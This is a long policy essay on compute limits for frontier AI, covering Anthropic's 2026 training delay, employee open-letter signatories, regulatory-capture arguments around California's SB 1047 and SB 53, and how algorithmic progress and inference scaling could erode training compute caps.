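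The move is evidence against the view that Anthropic cares only about money. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not pace AI development on its own, since it wanted the whole industry to act together. Five weeks later, it slowed part of its work alone. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thought the new measures had "real costs attached". He lists the reassignment of staff, which may have cost Anthropic more than the delay itself. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads.

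Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The analyst Jeff Pu, cited by 金融界, forecast that Anthropic's annualised revenue would grow by about 10 percent in November. If growth continued at that monthly rate, depended entirely on the next model, and was pushed back six weeks by the delay, revenue at any later date would be about 12 percent lower than without the delay, or roughly $10 billion a year at October's level. This is an upper limit, and the true cost is surely smaller, because the existing models continue to sell and Anthropic can use chips it had reserved for pretraining to serve customers.

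Sceptics can point to several facts about Anthropic's training delay. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days but adopted 14, a gap that Reuters attributed to the pressure of balancing safety against investors' wishes. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that the evaluators at METR had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would make 92 weeks of progress at the old rate in a year. The AI Futures Project expected the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei also announced the delay eleven days after the company's stock market listing, when the first public investors had already bought their shares.

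Those investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on the day of the announcement, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's duty to the public. The price rise seems to refute that.

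It is poor evidence, though. The shares had already gained 10.98 percent on the previous trading day, before the essay came out, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) shows. Rumours also circulated on November 30 that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. At most, one can conclude that any fear of the delay was too small to outweigh the good news. That does little to support Anthropic's reputation for sacrifice either, since shareholders who aren't worried by a delay presumably think it will cost them little.

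Amodei maintains that Anthropic has given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, at many points for its mission. The November measures make that easier to believe, and a company run purely for profit would probably not have moved its senior capability leads to safety work. With these measures, Anthropic gave up calendar time, staff and the early use of new models. But none of the measures Parekh lists reduces the compute it may buy or use, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a compute limit.

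### Who signed the July letter

Another way to test the commercial explanation is to compare people's views with their financial stakes. If money drives opposition to compute limits, the people with the most money at stake should oppose them most.

The largest sample of insiders is the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' open letter of July 28, 2026, which asked the US government to support pacing tools. A copy of that day's signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 the letter had 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division.

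In an open letter, frontier lab employees wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capability might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they wanted an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The letter, reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not mention compute.

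Endorsing the letter committed the companies to fairly little. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter requested tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders soon asked for more. He wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' past promises to stop if they couldn't control their models, and told them to pause at once. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had by then locked down its Astra model but had no interest in an extended pause, and Altman still meant to release Astra soon.

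The signatures are still evidence of who was willing to call publicly for a way to slow the work that pays them. Google earns most of its money from advertising and would comfortably survive a slowdown in frontier AI. Anthropic sells little besides its models, and by June the press was discussing its coming stock market listing. If financial interest alone determined who signed, Google's staff would have signed most readily and Anthropic's least.

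The opposite happened in a count that Mowshowitz quotes, where 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind. The headcounts are rough figures from LinkedIn. Google's, about 10,000, is far too small for the whole company, so its true rate was probably even lower.

This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the theory, but the companies differ in other ways. Amodei signed, which made it easy for his employees to follow. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, and Amodei writes that many of them joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Over 90 percent of employees at each company didn't sign, and nobody has recorded why.

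Views also vary widely among people with similar stakes. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while believing that the current pace of development was not yet dangerous. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40 percent. David Clyde, one of the OpenAI signatories most alarmed by the pace, works on pretraining, the stage that a training compute cap would restrict most directly. He was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

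### Whether views follow the money

People outside the companies mostly ask for more than the letter's signatories did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, thought the letter was far too soft. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers would immediately close a bridge over a similar disagreement about its safety. A different open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence had collected over 50,000 signatures in 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

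Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK government's AI Security Institute. After the summer's security incidents, he argued that nobody at a frontier developer could rationally continue capabilities research, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, was not yet ready to agree. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, wanted something much milder. He and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progressing much faster than it does today. A company could make plenty of money under such a slowdown.

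So the strength of what people ask for does seem to follow their financial stake, at least among those who speak in public, but their choice of tool follows it less clearly. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell, and Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, left OpenAI in 2024. It proposed limits on research compute, but it considers a good system of risk assessments better. Ideally, outside assessors would judge how dangerous each company's work was, and the government would set a maximum risk. The project argues that a constant percentage cap produces most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less valuable. Mowshowitz also found risk assessments the most interesting of the project's options, although he liked the idea of reserving some compute for safety.

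Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, signed the July letter but warned against "arbitrary thresholds" that fail to capture true risk. That objection would apply to a poorly chosen compute limit, and it is close to the AI Futures Project's point that the pace of progress is only a rough proxy for danger. People with nothing to gain from scaling also hold this view, so Meta's profits can't be its only appeal.

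Insiders and outsiders still differ on compute. The AI Futures Project was willing to recommend a compute limit for now, though it prefers something else in the long run, and *Keep the Future Human* also came from outside the frontier developers. No frontier developer has proposed a binding limit on its own research compute. That fits the prediction that authors who don't earn money from scaling are more willing to accept a limit. But these are a few prominent people and organisations rather than a survey, and they may differ in much more than their finances.

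Selection could produce the whole difference even if money changed no one's mind. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all AI safety researchers favour compute limits. Suppose also that 10 percent of those who favour limits take a job at a frontier developer, because most of the others are uncomfortable working there, while 30 percent of those who doubt limits do. Supporters would then make up 25 percent of the safety researchers inside the companies and about 56 percent of those outside.

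Employees who come to believe that development should stop are more likely to resign, so former employees will sound more alarmed than current ones even if leaving had no effect on their views. Giving up a well-paid job over safety is a reason to take someone's sincerity seriously. It doesn't show that the colleagues who stayed are insincere, since they may have judged the danger to be smaller.

Selection in hiring is also compatible with a commercial explanation of companies' behavior. A developer could end up with a safety team skeptical of compute limits without ever pressuring its staff, because it hired people who were comfortable helping to build larger models. Its managers would then hear honest advice that happened to suit the business.

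Researchers would need to follow the same people as their stakes changed to separate the effect of money from the effect of selection. Anthropic's listing may make this possible, because once employees can sell their shares, some will sell most of them while keeping the same job and colleagues. If those employees then warm to compute limits faster than those who keep their shares, money was probably influencing their views, although people who already expect a slowdown might be the first to sell.

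## Does the fear of regulatory capture keep compute limits off the agenda?

Fear of regulatory capture could keep compute limits out of safety plans in two ways. Compute limits might entrench the largest AI companies, which would give anyone a good reason to avoid such limits. Or developers might stay silent because critics would accuse them of wanting that outcome. Even a false accusation can deter a company, so the two claims need separate evidence.

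*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Most commentators on AI use the term more narrowly, for the case the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. Under the wider definition, a company has also captured a rule if its lobbying makes the rule too weak to matter.

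### How a rule can protect the companies it regulates

The simplest way regulation could favor big companies is by imposing a fixed cost. If tests, audits and security cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.1 percent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million loses half. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, accepts that big companies find compliance easier but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, all subject to food safety rules.

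Exempting small companies removes most of this effect. If the duties begin at $500 million of revenue, no company loses more than 4 percent in the example. A high compute threshold does much the same, because training a model above it is already very expensive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers among the main advantages of thresholds. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

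A fixed threshold comes to cover smaller companies over time, though, because a dollar buys more compute each year. Anthropic's proposed federal law therefore adds tests of revenue and research spending. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also wants the government to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. A capability threshold with no revenue test would cover a start-up that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. That may be right for safety, but small companies would lose some of their protection.

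Licences carry a greater risk of capture. A three-month wait for permission could ruin a start-up with only one model, but is just a nuisance for a company with others on sale. Officials must also judge whether each application is good enough, so companies have a strong incentive to influence them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process that is too expensive for any generic drug to get through.

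A training compute cap doesn't restrict a company whose training runs already stay within it. Suppose the leading developer plans a run of 10²⁸ FLOP and its challenger can afford 10²⁷. If the cap is 10²⁷, both train at 10²⁷ and the leader loses its tenfold advantage. The cap protects the leader only if the leader has already trained its larger model and may keep selling it, since nobody else could then legally train one with as much compute.

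A cap on research compute could favor established companies, depending on how regulators calculate each company's allowance. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover (2026) includes such a cap among his preferred stopgaps and suggests setting it at zero, or at 10 percent of compute spending at the end of 2026. If the 10 percent were based on each company's own spending, a company that spent $60 billion would get $6 billion, one that spent $6 billion would get $600 million, and one founded in 2027 would get nothing. A limit of zero would give all three the same allowance.

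| Rule | Who bears the burden first | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and audits for every developer | Small companies, relative to their revenue | Protects large companies |
| Tests and audits above high compute and revenue thresholds | The largest companies | Small, if regulators keep the thresholds up to date |
| A licence before training or release | Companies with a single product | Protects large companies, especially if officials have wide discretion |
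| The same training compute cap for everyone | The company planning the largest run | Narrows the leader's advantage, unless it keeps an older model above the cap |
| A research compute cap based on each company's past spending | Newcomers | Freezes the ranking |

Some compute rules would entrench the largest companies, but a uniform training cap mostly wouldn't. The risk of entrenchment is a poor reason to leave limits off the agenda, though it does justify drafting them carefully.

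### What the critics accuse developers of

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Accusations of regulatory capture were common that year. Wei and colleagues cite examples from the investor Marc Andreessen, from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and from Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. They question the sincerity of accusations that suit the accuser's business. Meta and Hugging Face both depended on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and strict licensing could have made those models hard to publish. That autumn LeCun called the attitude of rival developers "incredibly arrogant" and argued that openness encourages competition, in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Meta’s AI chief says OpenAI’s and Google DeepMind’s AI optimism is overblown*.

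Anthropic later became the main target. On October 14, 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

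LeCun made a similar accusation after Anthropic published an account of a largely automated cyberattack and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his complaint that companies like Anthropic use dubious studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models. This is a serious objection to some safety rules. A rule that requires developers to prevent later misuse is much harder on open models than on closed ones, because developers cannot recall downloaded weights. But a cap on training compute would apply equally to both.

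Amodei has partly conceded the point about competition. In July 2026 he wrote that a ban on open-weight models would shield American developers such as Anthropic from competitors, but that this had never been his goal and he had never advocated a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. When Sacks repeated his charge in August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

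The accusation of regulatory capture came closest to compute limits in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The blogger Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". A uniform slowdown would keep the leader ahead, but a fixed cap on training compute would let the others catch up. A leader who wanted to answer this criticism would therefore have a reason to propose a cap.

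Some critics object mainly to who is writing the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (New Republic, 2026), Noah calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most early commentary on OpenAI's governance proposals that year was about why OpenAI had written them. A developer that proposed a compute cap could expect the same question about its motives.

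### Does the accusation deter developers?

The best evidence that fear of regulatory capture keeps compute limits off the agenda is a remark by Amodei about SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic supported in 2025. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he praised the bill for distinguishing between large and small companies, and said Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". In a later statement, he said Anthropic had supported the bill's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and had proposed an early version of it.

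The fear of being accused of regulatory capture therefore seems to have affected Anthropic's policy by adding an exemption to a rule that Anthropic still supported. A compute cap could have a similar exemption. Despite the bill's exemption, Sacks accused Anthropic of capture a few weeks after it endorsed the bill. If a company is accused of capture for supporting a disclosure law that exempts start-ups, it has little reputation left to protect by keeping quiet about compute.

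Anthropic has also gone on to ask for much stronger rules. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that its advocacy continued "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He had already proposed mandatory tests and giving the government power to block models. On the day he published that proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

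OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It proposed an international inspection agency within a week of Altman's Senate testimony, so the first criticism didn't stop it from calling for oversight. Over the next two years, it opposed both of California's main AI safety bills. The criticism may have led it to stop asking for regulation, but a company that wanted to avoid the cost of regulation would have done the same.

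### What the companies did in California

SB 1047 and SB 53 are useful tests because both used a compute threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans and tests, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, used the same compute threshold, reserved its heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold, and mostly required them to publish their safety procedures.

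| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave the amended bill guarded approval | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | No position listed |
| Meta | Opposed, citing "concerns" | Called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed it | No position listed |

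These positions come from *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of the companies' lobbying. It counts Anthropic as neutral on the final version of SB 1047, whereas Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes the company as supporting it. Amodei's letter to Newsom can be read either way, because he wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain.

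If large companies had expected SB 1047 to protect them from competitors, they would have had a strong reason to support it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did trade groups that represent big developers. Musk was the one company leader who endorsed it, and his company was a newcomer founded in 2023. A company might still oppose a rule that keeps rivals out if complying costs more than the protection is worth, but then its reason is the cost rather than a fear of regulatory capture.

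The known objections also suggest that entrenchment was not the concern. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic's concern about SB 1047 was the long list of precise tests, which he thought too rigid for such a fast-moving field. He did not complain about the threshold. Newsom thought the threshold was too lenient on small developers, because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

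SB 1047's threshold did leave publishers of open models, such as Meta, responsible for changes they couldn't control. A model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) counted as a new model only if the extra training took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Below that, it was a derivative, and the original developer's duties extended to it. This spared start-ups that adapted other companies' models. A cap on training compute would not make the original developer liable for other people's changes.

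An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had lobbied to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. This is capture in the wider sense, and it would result in less regulation. In the study's 17 interviews, most experts feared this kind of outcome, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

The interviews date from early 2024, and none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. One thought that developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. They have since done so, but large developers still show little sign of asking for barriers. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because industry might capture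 it, finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades.

Later research also suggests that industry influence mostly weakens rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in news articles about major AI events and found that the most common justification for capture was that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

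Companies may exert most of their influence outside formal consultations. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of equal length. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material, at least in public comments. The study can't rule out influence through private meetings, which the experts in the 2024 interviews considered important.

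Capture may therefore help explain why compute limits are rare, but in the opposite way to the one critics of Altman and Amodei have in mind. Companies that can persuade lawmakers to narrow a reporting threshold can probably also persuade them not to consider a cap. By September 2025, a political fund involving OpenAI executives Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane reportedly had more than $100 million to spend on candidates friendly to the industry. Such a fund can discourage lawmakers from proposing a limit without any developer arguing against one in public.

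### Is a numerical limit easier or harder to capture?

Some of the people who worry most about capture favour compute limits for that reason. Westover criticises plans that would let a company proceed once outside auditors accept its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue. He expects the result to be "safetywashing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing dangerously with official approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

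The AI Futures Project had made a related argument in August, even though it prefers risk assessments in the long run. A government can't easily use a general compute limit to punish a company it dislikes, because the same rule applies to every frontier developer. A company might still bribe officials to ignore forbidden work, but investigators could compare its compute records with the limit. With a safety case, it would be very hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

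Anthropic has particular reason to care about favouritism. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and by then Sacks had been attacking the company for months. Amodei tried to guard against favouritism in his proposal that month, which limited the government's blocking power to four named risks and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He still chose a system in which officials would have to judge whether a model's risks were acceptable.

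Numerical limits can be captured too, mainly while lawmakers are writing them. Companies can lobby for a higher number, as they did in Europe, or for a definition of safety research broad enough to cover much of their ordinary work. But this lobbying would happen largely in public and before the limit took effect, whereas a licensing agency makes a new judgement about every model.

A developer worried mainly about capture should therefore have preferred a uniform compute cap to a licensing or testing agency, but Altman in 2023 and Amodei in 2026 both proposed such an agency.

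## Do better algorithms make a compute limit useless?

A compute cap restricts only what developers put into a model, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The erosion argument is that a cap that is safe today will therefore allow dangerous models within a few years, even if every company obeys it. A testing agency doesn't share this weakness, because it examines what the finished model can do.

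Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. After t months, a developer that stays within a fixed cap C can build a model that would once have taken

C × 2^(t/h)

If h is 8 months, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves three times in two years. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could then legally train a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the cap began. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

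The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long anyone could enforce a cap. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP now occupies 10,000 A100 chips for a year. After ten halvings, which would take less than seven years at eight months each, the same result would need only about ten chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a system of limits on training compute, but expects such limits to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method.

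### How fast efficiency improves

To measure efficiency, researchers can pick a level of capability and see how much less compute later models need to reach it, or pick an amount of compute and see how much more capable later models are. Both methods appear in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The first gives h directly.

The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models by Anson Ho and colleagues, and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It covers only pre-training, and developers have since made large gains in post-training, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included. He put an 80 percent chance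 on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold.

Ho calls the evidence on algorithmic progress "pretty shoddy". Few developers publish how much compute they use, so some estimates depend on a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth as much training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 244-million-fold in a year.

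The highest serious estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an older score falls. The sixtyfold figure is an average that depends on how capability levels are weighted, and the median across levels was sixteenfold.

Estimates from smaller models are much lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) examines a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. With the size of the model and the data held fixed, better methods alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Including better use of data raises that factor to about 2.2. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model,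 had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates and also gets about 2.5-fold a year. Its main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model rather than train one, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | Cap after two years that matches 10²⁶ FLOP today |
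|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small model, same data | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, Ho's 2026 guess | All training | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, high estimate | Matching older scores | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

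The largest value in the last column is more than a thousand times the smallest. A regulator who relied on the wrong row could set a cap that restrains nobody or one that bans models everyone already considers safe.

The highest figures probably overstate the problem for a cap on the strongest models. Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it can't help anyone surpass the best capped model if nobody has trained a model above the cap, though it helps weaker developers reach that level with less compute. Models that already exceed the cap when it is set can still serve as teachers. The rule in *Keep the Future Human* that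 counts both models' compute guards against this.

### Gains that depend on scale

The erosion formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate whether or not developers use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements yielded less than a twofold gain in efficiency, and all of them together yielded less than a tenfold gain, whereas the 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

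They attribute much of the gap to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they estimate a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct.

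Both changes save more compute as models get larger. Developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year over this period, so some of the apparent progress from new inventions may have come from a few old ones saving more compute at larger scales. A fixed cap would end that part of the progress, because a developer held at 10²⁶ FLOP already gets the transformer's full advantage at that size. The halving time would then be longer than it was before the cap, and the cap would last longer than the formula suggests.

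It is hard to say how much longer. The experiments were tiny, and Ho notes that an earlier version of the results extrapolated them by a factor of about 100,000. The experiments also leave out post-training and most improvements in data. Ho observes that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Better data would keep helping developers under a training cap.

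### Using more compute after training

A developer can also stay under a training cap and compensate by using more compute when the model runs. Since late 2024, companies have sold "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. More steps take more inference compute and often produce better answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord set out what this could do to compute rules. In the example in Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This follows from a rule of thumb in his earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

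effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

For the example, that gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or nearly 27. In the February essay, Ord thought this threatened to break the whole approach of training compute thresholds. In the October version, he says only that it complicates them. He writes that gains from extra inference often level off, and that the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute.

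Ruiloba Portilla (2026) has since tested the idea on published results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for MIRI's technical governance team. The project compared how many tokens (words or pieces of words) models had to produce to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That is a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the project's text gives 1.4.

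Even 14 may overstate the compute needed, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers split extra training compute equally between model size and data, a model with a tenth of the training compute is about 3.2 times smaller. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four to five times the compute, so a developer could get around a training cap with less compute than the token counts suggest.

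But thinking longer only helps up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period, and that models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. Larger models also tended to gain more from thinking longer on the harder tests. For example, OpenAI released two models together, the larger trained with nine times as much compute as the smaller. On a test of scientific programming, the larger one improved about five times as much per extra token. The data are sparse, mostly cover science and mathematics, and rely on estimates where developers keep training compute secret. Still, they suggest that inference adds a limited amount to what models can do under a training cap, whereas better algorithms keep adding more.

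A regulator could allow for a limited gain from better algorithms by setting the cap lower from the start. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about tenfold for future improvements in post-training. Ord's example would need a margin of almost a thousandfold, which most companies would find much harder to accept.

Developers also have to pay for extra inference every time they use the model. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once. A training cap would therefore still hamper a company that wanted to run a vast number of AI researchers, but it would do much less to stop someone who wanted one very good answer to a question about a biological weapon.

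Inference can also help train the next model. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. Within 36 hours it surpassed the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its final version played at a professional level even without looking ahead. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no developer succeed with this method on language models, and he was unsure whether it would work. If it does, a cap that counts only the final training run will miss much of the compute that made the model capable.

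Lawmakers can close most of this gap by defining training compute to include more than pre-training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act already counts compute used to generate training data and to fine-tune a model before release. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute. That reason is now much weaker, since xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, released in 2025, as on pre-training.

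### Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, made a broader objection in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarizes her essay for policymakers, disputes both steps in the reasoning behind compute thresholds. It argues that more compute doesn't always make a model more capable, and that a more capable model isn't always more dangerous, because the danger also depends on its training data and how people use it.

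Much of the evidence for the first claim consists of small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are compared by size rather than training compute, and a developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more text. But the general point is sound. Cohere lists better data, fine-tuning, tool use and new designs as ways to improve a model without much more compute, and most of them have become more important since.

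Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges thresholds, which are meant only as a first filter. If a harmless model exceeds one, the developer does some tests and paperwork, and officials can then drop the extra requirements.

This defends thresholds better than it defends caps. Developers can't train a model that would exceed a cap, so nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless. Hooker's critique is therefore a good reason to reserve caps for when large general-purpose models as a class look too dangerous to build. It is also a reason to test models below a cap, since some may be more dangerous than their compute suggests.

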